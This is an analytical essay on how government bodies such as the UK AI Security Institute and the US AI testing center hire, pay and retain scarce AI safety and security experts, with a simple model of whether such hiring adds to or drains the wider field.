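# Government agencies as employers of AI, biosecurity and nuclear experts

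## How a government employer can add to or subtract from a field

Governments have employed scientists, engineers and diplomats for decades to lower the risk of very large disasters from nuclear weapons and epidemics. They began doing the same for advanced AI in 2023, when the UK set up a public body to test the most capable models and the US followed. People with the right skills are scarce, and companies, universities and nonprofit groups want them too. A government employer can add to a field by bringing in people who would otherwise have worked on something else, and by giving them work that nobody outside government could do. It can also reduce what the field gets done if it moves people who were already doing good work into jobs where they achieve less.

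The work differs a good deal from field to field. AI testers measure what a model can do and how well its safeguards hold. *Our First Year*, by Ilott and Leung, describes three methods that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) combines. Automated sets of hundreds of questions give a quick reading of a model's abilities. In red-teaming, experts on a particular threat probe the model through detailed scenarios. In uplift studies, novices or students attempt a potentially harmful task with AI so that researchers can see whether it helps them. The US counterpart is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Under its earlier name, CAISI, it described similar tests of cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, along with work on voluntary standards. Biodefense staff keep stockpiles of drugs and vaccines, pay companies to develop new ones and plan for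 an epidemic or the deliberate release of a pathogen. Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Energy Department, oversee the maintenance of American warheads and manage programs to keep nuclear material out of the wrong hands. Arms control staff at the State Department negotiate treaties and judge whether other governments comply with them.

### Ways of working for a government

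Most US civil service posts require open competition. A new permanent employee normally serves one year on probation and needs three years of continuous service in total to reach full career status, according to *Competitive Hiring*, a guide from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's central personnel agency. Agencies can bypass some of the usual selection rules and hire directly only if OPM finds a severe shortage of candidates or a critical need.

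Fixed-term appointees are government employees whose jobs have an end date. US rules distinguish temporary appointments, which last up to a year, from term appointments, which last more than one year and up to four. Neither gives the holder permanent status. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) allows term appointments of up to ten years for certain scientific and technical posts.

A secondee keeps an employer outside government and works for a department on loan. The UK Civil Service's *Civil Service Secondments* requires the home organization to agree to the loan. The person stays on that organization's contract and usually on its payroll, and the department typically repays the cost. The loan should not exceed two years without a specific business reason. The US version operates under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which covers universities, state and local governments, and nonprofits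 that a federal agency has certified as eligible. OPM's *Intergovernment Personnel Act* limits loans to two years, with a possible two-year extension. The two sides negotiate who pays, so the agency may pay all or none of the cost. The agreement should guarantee the secondee's old job or a comparable one, and agencies should not offer secondees permanent posts. A secondee may lead a project but may not appraise or discipline federal staff. OPM thinks agencies underuse the scheme, partly because they wrongly believe it is cumbersome and expensive.

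Guest researchers work alongside an agency's staff without becoming its employees. In December 2025, CAISI was offering guest researcher arrangements as well as ordinary federal jobs and collaborations with nonprofits.

Contractor employees do government work for a company or university that holds a government contract. They make up the great majority of workers in the US nuclear weapons complex. In *National Nuclear Security Administration* (2024), the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the NNSA's federal workforce at about 1,800. Those officials oversee more than 55,000 contractor employees, about thirty each. The contractors recruit and pay these employees, so a count of civil servants alone would miss nearly all the people who work on the weapons.

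How a government employs an expert affects what the rest of the field gives up. A nonprofit that lends a researcher for two years can expect her back, though in the US it may have to keep paying her while she is away. If she takes a permanent government post, the nonprofit no longer has to pay her salary, but it loses her for as long as she stays there.

### Absorptive capacity and the counterfactual

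Absorptive capacity is how many more skilled people a field or an employer can put to useful work in a given time. (The phrase comes from business research, where it means a firm's ability to take in new knowledge and use it.) Money limits it, but a field with money can still be unable to grow. Late in 2025, MATS Research, which runs a training program for people entering AI safety, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. The main shortage they described was of senior people who could supervise others. Each can mentor only so many juniors before quality drops, so organizations with funds still turn away promising candidates. Some larger organizations could have used more people, but internal headcount rules stopped them from hiring.

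MATS Research presents these findings as impressions from interviews, few of which concerned policy work. Still, *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* is consistent with them, reporting that senior operators are scarce and that only a few dozen people worldwide work as grantmakers in AI safety.

A new government institute adds funded posts, so the field can employ more people. But if it fills its senior posts with people who were supervising juniors elsewhere, it also removes some of the places where juniors could have learned the work.

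The counterfactual of a hire is what would have happened without it. This includes what the person would have done instead, and what would have been done in the post if somebody else, or nobody, had filled it. The philosopher William MacAskill gives a simple case in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013). A charity worker saves ten lives a week. If she had turned the job down, the charity would have hired the next candidate, who would have saved nine. Her taking the job therefore saves one extra life a week.

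MacAskill's result depends heavily on his assumptions that many good people want the job and that the charity's runner-up is nearly as good as its first choice. Two years later, the careers advice group he had co-founded was more cautious. 80,000 Hours' *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015) advises against confidently concluding from replaceability that a job has little impact without a much more detailed analysis, and says that a person who fits a post well is probably not especially replaceable. This point has some force for government agencies, because when an agency has posts it cannot fill, there may be no runner-up, and the whole value of the post then depends on the hire.

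### The net effect of hiring

One can judge an employer's overall effect by comparing the field as it is with the field as it would be if the employer had hired none of its staff, ignoring the runner-up for each post. For hires who already worked in the field, the effect is their value inside government minus their value in their old jobs. Hires who are new to the field add their whole value inside government, because their old jobs contributed nothing to it.

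Suppose an employer makes N hires, of whom a share s are newcomers. Let v be the average value of a hire inside government, and w the average value that the recruits from the field had in their old jobs. Then

net effect = N × [v − (1 − s) × w]

In this example with invented numbers, a typical specialist outside government contributes 1 unit to the field per year. An agency hires four such specialists and six newcomers who previously contributed nothing. If each hire produces 1.5 units a year at the agency, the agency produces 15 units, 4 units of outside work are lost, and the net gain is 11. If slow procedures or poor management limit each hire to 0.5 units, the agency produces 5 and the net gain falls to 1. If all ten hires are specialists from the field and produce 0.5 units each, the agency still produces 5, but 10 units of outside work are lost, for a net loss of 5.

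The table gives the net effect of ten hires for other mixtures, in the same invented units.

| Recruits from the field | Newcomers | Each worth 0.5 inside | Each worth 1 inside | Each worth 1.5 inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| 7 | 3 | −2 | +3 | +8 |
| 4 | 6 | +1 | +6 | +11 |
| 1 | 9 | +4 | +9 | +14 |

A government employer adds to a field when v/w, the productivity of the government job relative to the old one, is greater than 1 − s, where s is the share of staff who are new to the field. An agency that takes 40 percent of its staff from the field breaks even if its jobs are 40 percent as productive as the jobs those people left. If it takes everyone from the field, its jobs must be as productive as the old ones to break even. An agency that recruits widely can therefore be rather inefficient and still do good.

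A loss of this kind would be hard to see from outside. The agency in the losing case still produces five units of real work every year, including reports and test results, but nobody records the missing ten units. 80,000 Hours' *Counterfactuals and how they change our view of what does good* describes an eager bystander who pushes paramedics aside and revives an injured person, but damages the patient's spine. The bystander saves the patient's life but leaves them worse off than the paramedics would have, since the paramedics would have brought about a full recovery.

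Averages can mislead in two ways. First, agencies may well hire the more senior people in a field, and a researcher who supervises several others is worth more than 1 unit where she is. If the four recruits were worth 2 units each in their old jobs, the gain of 11 falls to 7 and the gain of 1 becomes a loss of 3. Second, the value of a hire changes as the employer grows, because hiring beyond its absorptive capacity lowers v. Suppose the agency that gained 11 units hires ten more people in the same proportions but has nobody left to supervise them, so each is worth only 0.3 units. Together they produce 3 units, but the field loses 4 elsewhere. The agency as a whole still shows a gain of 10, even though its latest round of hiring did harm.

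### What the sum leaves out

Counting the loss from hiring a newcomer as zero leaves out any loss outside the field. A software engineer who leaves a bank or a hospital was presumably doing something of value there. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, counts a similar loss as a social cost when a state loan keeps a business going, because the business uses workers and premises that other firms might have used more productively. A hire can therefore be a clear gain for AI safety or biodefense and a smaller one for the country. A newcomer might also have been about to enter the field anyway, through a company or a nonprofit. In that case the field does lose something, and the agency's gain is smaller than it looks.

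Vacancies left behind have the opposite effect, because the old employer will usually try to fill a job that the sum treats as lost. Benjamin Todd's 2012 thesis, *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, criticizes comparing a worker with a single hypothetical replacement, since the replacement also leaves a job, which somebody else then fills, and so on in a chain. The field gains a person if the chain ends with a newcomer, but if it ends with a post that stays empty, the field loses whatever that post produced. In the earlier example, an agency hired all ten of its staff from the field and caused a loss of 5. If each old employer found a newcomer worth 0.6 units, the field would give up only 0.4 units per move, or 4 in all, and the loss of 5 would become a gain of 1. Such replacements are easiest to find for junior posts. Posts for senior supervisors, whom MATS Research found in short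 supply, are more likely to stay empty or go to someone from elsewhere in the same field.

A one-year sum also leaves out training. A newcomer might spend two years in an agency at 0.5 units a year and then five years at a nonprofit at 1 unit a year. The agency gets one unit from her and the field gets six in total, provided she would not have entered it otherwise. Government experience may be worth more than most kinds of training, at least for policy work. MATS Research's interviewees said the main gap among candidates for governance roles was policy knowledge combined with direct government experience. Much of what people in these roles need to know, including how agencies work and when a proposal has a chance, can't be learned from reading.

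The largest omission is probably authority. Only a state can sign an arms control treaty or keep a nuclear arsenal, so even a brilliant analyst outside government can do neither job. In AI, the state's advantage is mostly access. AISI's *About* lists pre-release use of leading models and a privileged view of how companies develop them, and The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the institute works with Britain's national security agencies to prepare for new threats. This access raises v, perhaps by a lot. Results from a competent test that reach the company and the minister before release could do more good than results from a better test published six months afterward.

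How much authority adds depends on the powers that a government has chosen to take. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) contrasts the center with the US road safety regulator, which crashes vehicles into walls, publishes the data and uses it to set national standards. AI companies submit their models to the center voluntarily. They can withdraw that access or give it to a private tester instead, so this part of the advantage does not belong to the state alone. Secrecy can also limit what government work adds to a field. Ilott and Leung wrote that AISI never endorses a model as safe and cannot release all its results, since they often contain sensitive material. A researcher who moves from a university to such a body may become less useful to the colleagues who used to build on her papers, even if she becomes more useful to ministers.

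## The UK AI Security Institute

AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak said in a May 2026 New York Times report on the institute, reprinted by The Star, that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. In June 2023 he launched the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), to assess the risks of the most advanced models.

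Early on, a minister told an MP that the department had 14 AI researchers, all in the taskforce, according to Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*. In November 2023 Sunak hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

Peter Kyle, science secretary in the Labour government that followed Sunak's, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) said the new name better fitted a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Other parts of his department would handle bias and freedom of speech. He also set up a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office, and told the institute to test models from any source, whether or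 not they were openly released. AISI does not have to hire every expert this work needs. Kyle said it worked closely with the Ministry of Defence's science laboratory on the risks of AI in chemistry and biology, and with the National Cyber Security Centre.

Much of AISI's leadership changed in 2026. In May the interim director was Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. In June AISI advertised for two equal co-leaders: a director to run policy, national security and operations, and a chief research officer to run the science. In July the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced a new AI Taskforce, serving the prime minister under Lord Vallance, a former government chief scientific adviser. Ollie Ilott, a DSIT director general who had co-written AISI's account of its first year, took charge of the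 taskforce in August, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

Ilott's co-author, Jade Leung, was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI until the end of September, when she gave up both full-time jobs for personal reasons. According to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), she became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the new taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford. By late November, AISI's website listed Geoffrey Irving as a former chief scientist, and two new directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, had written the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

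The institute also seems to have changed departments. The government's page for AISI lists it under the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, although AISI's website still listed DSIT as its parent at the end of November. Ilott and Leung still advise on AI inside government, so the field has probably lost less than the institute. But AISI has had to replace several of its most senior people within a few months, and people who can supervise others are the hardest to find in this field.

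### How many people work there

Public figures for AISI's size differ by a factor of two, mostly because they count different people. A minister's written answer to Parliament (Bhatti 2024, *Artificial Intelligence*) gave a total of roughly 200 officials in February 2024 for the institute and DSIT's AI Policy Directorate combined. The directorate had its own teams for regulation, strategy and international work. DSIT's annual report for the year to March 2026 (DSIT 2026) put AISI's technical staff alone at over 100. The New York Times wrote in May that the institute had roughly 100 employees. A month later, the advert for the director's post (AI Security Institute, *Director AISI*) gave a figure of approximately 200 staff, over 100 of them technical.

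| Date | Figure | Who is in it |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | 14 | Researchers in the Frontier AI Taskforce |
| February 2024 | About 200 | The institute and DSIT's AI Policy Directorate |
| March 2026 | Over 100 | Technical staff of the institute |
| May 2026 | About 100 | "Employees", in The New York Times |
| June 2026 | About 200 | All staff of the institute, over 100 of them technical |

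The advert is the best guide to the total number of staff, since AISI wrote it for candidates who would have to manage the institute. The newspaper most likely mistook the number of technical staff for the number of employees. It may also have left out consultants and people on loan from other employers, both of whom AISI uses, but they would have to make up half the institute to explain the whole gap.

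Comparing the 14 researchers of 2023 with the 100 or more technical staff of 2026 gives a better measure of AISI's growth than the matching figures for 2024 and 2026. The increase is at least sevenfold in under three years. The other hundred or so staff work on policy, operations, delivery and national security. *Deputy Director Talent Operations*, an AISI job advert from March 2026, indicates that operations staff manage the budget, plan hiring, look after information security and obtain buildings, computing power and permission to use software. Researchers at a university or small nonprofit would do some of this themselves, so part of the value of a technical post at AISI depends on these colleagues.

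### Which rules AISI could set aside

UK law normally requires departments to appoint civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition. Such competitions are slow by the standards of AI companies. The people AISI wanted are used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026).

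The Commission, the independent regulator of civil service recruitment, can exempt an appointment from the requirement for fair and open competition under section 12 of the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010 if the needs of the civil service justify this. AISI approached the Commission in 2024. DSIT argued in its business case that the team had to be operating soon to meet an urgent goal, and that the rest of government lacked people with the necessary skills.

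The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals", which let AISI appoint a small number of people without open competition, but only if the job was of an agreed type and the selection included technical and behavioral interviews. AISI reported regularly on how it used them. Once satisfied, the Commission expanded the pilot and raised the number of exceptions DSIT could make. It has since offered the same arrangement to other organizations. It publishes the exceptions it approves for posts at director level and above.

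The waiver lets AISI hire without a competition, but AISI must still assess candidates, and the regulator monitors how it uses the waiver. The waiver also has a time limit. The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* describes exceptions as a way to bring in skills for a limited period, and gives AI as an example of a field where the civil service struggles to recruit. AISI used the normal route for its most senior vacancies in June 2026, with public adverts that promised fair and open competition.

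Hiring without a competition may also affect where staff come from. An employer that can approach people directly will tend to approach those it has heard of, and in a field as small as AI safety, these people often already do similar work. A public advert is more likely to reach someone outside the field, such as a software engineer at a bank. AISI advertises many technical posts, which reduces the problem, but direct hiring is the quickest route into the institute and probably also takes the most staff from other employers in the field.

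### From application to offer

Candidates for technical jobs submit a CV and a short written statement. They then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with AISI's leadership. AISI adapts the process to the role and the candidate, according to its *Careers* page. Candidates for other jobs submit a CV and have the same number of interviews, sometimes with a presentation or a take-home task. AISI follows civil service requirements in these interviews but does not insist on the usual rigid format of describing a situation, task, action and result.

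Even without a competition, this is a lot to fit into a week, and successful candidates must then pass a criminal record check and basic personnel checks before AISI can appoint them. AISI may hire quickly for a government body, but it will probably not often hire as fast as the companies do.

Candidates to lead the institute face a longer process. Under the adverts of June 2026, they had to submit a two-page CV and a statement of up to 750 words. Those shortlisted would then have an informal "fireside chat", do a task at home and meet staff in an exercise before a final panel interview.

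AISI can hire people of almost any nationality into technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Applicants for other jobs must meet the ordinary civil service requirements, for instance by being Commonwealth citizens or having settled status in the UK. Being able to hire foreign technical staff matters a good deal in a field whose largest employers are American. Xander Davies, who leads the red team, is a 25-year-old American who joined AISI after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. How much his hiring helped AI safety depends on whether he would otherwise have worked on a company's own safety team.

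AISI has hired many of its senior staff from AI companies and universities. Leung led the governance team at OpenAI before she joined. Irving and Chris Summerfield, the research director in mid-2026, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, according to AISI. Its other staff come from industry, academia, intelligence agencies and nonprofits. DSIT now also has a separate unit to recruit AI specialists into government.

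### Pay

The Commission's waiver covers how AISI chooses people, not their pay. Technical pay at AISI falls outside the framework that covers other digital and data specialists in government. It consists of a base salary and a technical allowance, which staff receive in their ordinary pay and can spend as they like. Most offers total between £65,000 and £145,000. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open invitation to researchers working on the control of AI agents, sets out the five levels.

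| Level | Base salary | Technical allowance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 |

The allowance makes up between 39 and 50 percent of total pay. The two highest levels have the same base salary, so the difference in pay between them comes entirely from the allowance. This arrangement lets AISI pay researchers far more without raising their base salaries, which presumably follow ordinary civil service grades. One drawback is that the employer's pension contribution of 28.97 percent applies only to the base salary. At the top level, the contribution is about £21,600 a year, compared with about £42,000 if it applied to the full £145,000.

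AISI offered its scientific leader, the chief research officer, at least £67,500 more than its director, a co-leader of equal rank. It offered the director between £100,000 and £162,500 and expected the appointee to stay at least three years. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert offered between £230,000 and £240,000 and asked for only one year. People who did not meet the usual nationality rules could also apply for the research post, through an alternative route that needed special approval.

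AISI pays staff below the leadership at most £145,000. Many staff have turned down packages worth several million dollars at AI companies, according to the New York Times report. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits AISI with bringing top technical people into government on lower salaries than the private sector pays. A gap that wide will put off many people whose main concern is money. Those who accept are likely to care about AI risk already, and some would have worked on it elsewhere for similar pay. The low ceiling may therefore save public money but draw more people away from the rest of the field, because it tilts recruitment away from newcomers.

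### The budget

AISI gives its funding as £66 million per financial year. The New York Times gives £360 million, or about $480 million, which must cover several years because it is nearly five and a half times the annual figure. That total can't be compared directly with the US center's funding, which the newspaper puts at about $10 million for 2026. At the newspaper's exchange rate, £66 million is about $88 million, nearly nine times the US center's budget. The Associated Press put the ratio at about eight, a difference that rounding and exchange rates could explain.

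On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI's testing and research and for developing technical standards. The Treasury did not say what period this sum covers, though the same announcement gave a yearly figure for research on how AI will affect jobs. If AISI received all of it in one year on top of its existing funding, its budget would nearly triple, to £186 million. Spread evenly over four years, it would add £30 million a year, an increase of about 45 percent.

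Pay and pensions for technical staff probably take up no more than about a quarter of AISI's existing £66 million budget. If AISI employed 100 technical staff and paid them all £145,000, their pay and pension contributions would come to about £16.7 million a year. The true figure must be lower because most of them earn less. The rest of the budget has to cover the other hundred or so staff, computing, security, offices and grants to outside researchers. One grant program, the Alignment Project, has awarded over £27 million to more than 60 teams.

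AISI could therefore afford to pay its researchers noticeably more. The salary ceiling seems to reflect a judgment about what the state can decently pay an official more than a lack of money, so extra funding will not remove it. The £120 million could buy more computing and support more teams outside government, but it won't by itself be enough to recruit a senior researcher who has a multimillion-dollar offer.

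AISI was also not advertising on a large scale shortly before the announcement. In October its job board had eight listings, at least four of which were invitations to express interest in case a job came up, including one for research director. One month's adverts are limited evidence, particularly since AISI can appoint some people without advertising, but they do not suggest that it has dozens of funded technical posts it cannot fill.

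### Conflicts of interest

An institute that recruits from AI companies will sometimes hire people who own part of a company it tests. The best-known case is Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded AISI and now chairs it. He was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the government. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023, and by May 2026 it was heading for a valuation of $900 billion, some 225 times as much. Hogarth probably gave up less than that multiple implies, because early investors own a smaller share of a company each time it issues new stock. He told The New York Times that the decision was "expensive" but right, and that it had not been trivial because he had a mortgage to pay.

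Staff below that level are bound by the Civil Service Code, which forbids officials to use what they learn at work for private gain. This rule is especially important at AISI, where a tester may know of a serious weakness in a model before the company's investors do. Selling shares removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but a researcher may still have friends at her old company or want to work there again. A candidate who holds stock in a fast-growing AI company may also have to give up future gains on her shares as well as a high salary, and such candidates are often the senior researchers AISI would most like to hire.

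### How far AISI works like a startup

AISI says it designed itself to be "like a startup in the government", with the authority of the state and the agility of a private company. There is some evidence that it works this way. It grew from 14 researchers to over 100 technical staff in less than three years, and persuaded a regulator to try a new way of hiring. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but withheld it from the public, AISI published test findings six days later. Three prime ministers from two parties have kept AISI going, and Andy Burnham, who took office in 2026, has praised Sunak for founding it.

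The institute's access to the prime minister would be hard for any private company to match. The directors dated their letter 29 November 2026, and Burnham read parts of it to a committee of MPs the next day. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. They believed, while stressing their uncertainty, that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. Burnham then proposed four principles, one of which was that independent experts should check how developers manage risk, possibly from inside the companies.

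Burnham added that his statement also drew on conversations with the companies and other leaders, so AISI does not deserve all the credit. Still, a research group outside government would rarely see its warning go from a letter to a prime minister's statement in a day. If Burnham's principle becomes policy, someone will have to employ people to do the checking, and they will need the same scarce skills that AISI already struggles to pay for.

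In other respects AISI is unlike a startup. It cannot offer shares, its salaries are capped, and it needs other parts of government to approve its software and help it secure buildings and computing power. Ministers decide what it works on, as Kyle showed when he dropped some subjects and added others in a single letter. A startup's founders can usually decide which customers to pursue, whereas AISI depends on companies that have no legal duty to give it their models. In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that it took 17 days to restore access.

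Other critics have focused on what AISI can see and what it publishes. The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers get no information about how the leading models are trained, and that they share much of their work only with certain agencies and companies. But AISI claims privileged access to the developers' methods. Both statements may be partly true if companies show AISI some of their safety work but keep the details of training to themselves. A candidate who joins hoping to see how models are made could still be disappointed. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, published in *The House*, a magazine about Parliament, Taylor (2026) asked whether the institute is still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grow.

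Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI has been highly effective, and their main worry about its workforce is that AISI will try to do too much. They call the technical staff its most critical asset and advise it against becoming a research funder. That advice is odd, because AISI already pays for research by more than 60 outside teams. Their own suggestions would also add to its work. They want AISI to help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, help the government buy those firms' services, and lead research on verifying what AI companies and AI agents do. Each of these may be worth doing, but they would all need time from the same hundred or so specialists, so AISI would have to either test fewer models or find more people who will work for £145,000 or less.

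## The US center for testing AI models

On President Joe Biden's instructions, the Commerce Department created a testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, in November 2023, the same month Britain's taskforce became an institute. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a research agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards but does not regulate companies. Elizabeth Kelly became its first director in February 2024 and Elham Tabassi its chief technology officer, and the institute received its first $10 million in March, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*.

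Under Kelly, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, as Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) reported. It also recruited researchers from industry, including Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI.

AISI has since grown under three prime ministers, while its American counterpart has changed its name twice and had three leaders between April and July 2026. The American center's researchers seem to have faced less upheaval than their directors, although press reports in early 2025 suggested the opposite.

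### How many people lost their jobs in 2025

Kelly left on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after Donald Trump returned to the presidency. On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, including 74 postdoctoral researchers and more than half the staff of the offices that carry out the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes American semiconductor production. Axios wrote that the cuts would leave the institute "gutted", and Fortune (2025) wrote that it seemed to be "effectively done for". Bloomberg Government's *Trump Team Plans Mass Firings at Key Agency for AI and Chips* (2025) noted that officials had not made a final decision on the number.

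On 3 March the department dismissed 73 people, about 15 percent of the number in the plan. All were probationary employees, who had recently joined or changed posts and were easier to dismiss. Nextgov's *NIST fires over 70 probationary employees* (2025) reported that NIST had hired 42 of them under the CHIPS Act, which leaves 31 from other parts of the agency.

None of the 73 were technical staff, according to Axios (2025). A few days earlier, Axios (2025) had reported that everyone at the institute had technical expertise. If both reports are right, none of the institute's staff lost their jobs in the March dismissals. Both reports relied on unnamed sources, and someone with technical expertise could hold a job that NIST does not class as technical. Still, the number of institute staff dismissed is probably zero or very close to it.

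| NIST in 2025 | People |
|---|---|
| Planned dismissals, as reported in February | 497 |
| Actual dismissals on 3 March | 73 |
| Of these, hired under the CHIPS Act | 42 |
| Of these, from the AI institute | Probably none |
| All departures during the year, for any reason | Over 700 |

*Federal Science Workforce Declines Sharply Under Trump* (Zhang, 2026) reports that NIST's workforce shrank by 17 percent in 2025. NIST completed no formal layoffs, and only about 80 of those who left used the deferred resignation program, which let federal staff resign and stay on full pay for some months. Zhang gives no separate figure for the AI institute, so some of its researchers may have resigned that year.

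The threat of dismissal may also have kept people from applying. Frazier (2025), in *A Self-Imposed AI Brain Drain*, predicted that AI experts who had considered government work would reconsider because it offered so little job security. He overstated the immediate loss by comparing the 497 with the 205 people who received AI doctorates in 2022, as if all 497 were AI experts, when many worked on semiconductor subsidies. But his prediction about recruitment does not depend on that number. A researcher weighing a job offer in March 2025 would have read that the institute was finished, and might never have seen the later reports that its staff had kept their jobs.

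### Two changes of name

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the first new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), on 3 June 2025. The Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) called CAISI "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick complained that governments had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

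The center's work changed less than this language suggests. Staff kept testing models for dangerous capabilities, but they also took on work more closely tied to competition between countries. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's official page, lists duties that include assessing rival countries' models for hidden backdoors and guarding against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. By the end of 2025, the center had seventeen tasks under the president's AI Action Plan.

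The second change followed from an executive order of 29 September 2026, in which Trump replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he also gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition. By the next afternoon, the new term was the heading of NIST's *Super intelligence* (2017), a web page the agency had first put up nine years earlier. Within two weeks, the center was using its present name, CAISSI.

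### Three heads in four months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the center. Burns, an AI researcher, had worked at OpenAI and then, from December 2024, at Anthropic. According to most press accounts, he held the job for four days.

The Daily Signal, a conservative news site, published the department's version. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, Burns was still onboarding when the department selected somebody else. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction, but did not say why.

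The Washington Post, as summarized by the trade publication MeriTalk, reported that Burns was already in the job when he was asked to resign, after the White House realized that he used to work for Anthropic. The government was then in a legal fight with the company, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, had declared Anthropic a risk to the national security supply chain.

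The two accounts differ on who made the decision and on whether Burns had really started. The second difference may be partly one of wording, since a new director could easily spend his first four days on onboarding. I think the Post's version is more likely to be complete, because the department must have known about Anthropic when it chose him. An objection from the White House would explain why the department changed its mind so quickly, and it has offered no other explanation.

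Whichever version is right, the episode left the center with fewer potential candidates. Much of its staff has worked at leading AI companies, and Anthropic is one of the few such companies. A researcher there who is considering a senior federal post now has to consider that they could resign from Anthropic and lose the new job within a week.

Chris Fall, a science administrator, replaced Burns. He had directed the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term and then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the government. He resigned on 20 July, after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* that the department had always intended his appointment to be temporary, although its April statement had simply called him the next director. Johnson reports in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months* that the department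 gave no further details about why he left.

Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, then became acting director. He had taken charge of NIST three weeks earlier and still runs it. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but had not done so by early November.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, wrote to Lutnick in August (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026). He called the lack of a permanent director dangerous at a time when Chinese models were improving quickly, and asked Lutnick to explain by 1 September why both men had left.

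### Closer to the White House

The administration is also changing who directs the center's senior staff. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, who heads the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, at about the time Burns arrived and left, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to help manage the center. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

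Critics cited by ABC News fear that this will politicize the center's work. They say officials close to the president could soften or suppress its findings on cybersecurity and biological weapons if the results embarrass the technology industry. The center's staff had already stopped publishing assessments of models by then.

Others expect the move to bring the center prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the center's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions on AI. The government's decision earlier in 2026 to put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models gives this argument some support. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the center's staff seem to have run tests days beforehand, but their results had little influence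 on the decision. The people with influence were those the president listened to, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary.

A testing body can work near the head of government without becoming political. Jade Leung advised the British prime minister while she was AISI's chief technology officer, and that access helped AISI. It matters more whether staff can report an unwelcome result and keep their jobs. The Burns affair suggests that an American official would have less reason than a British one to feel safe doing so.

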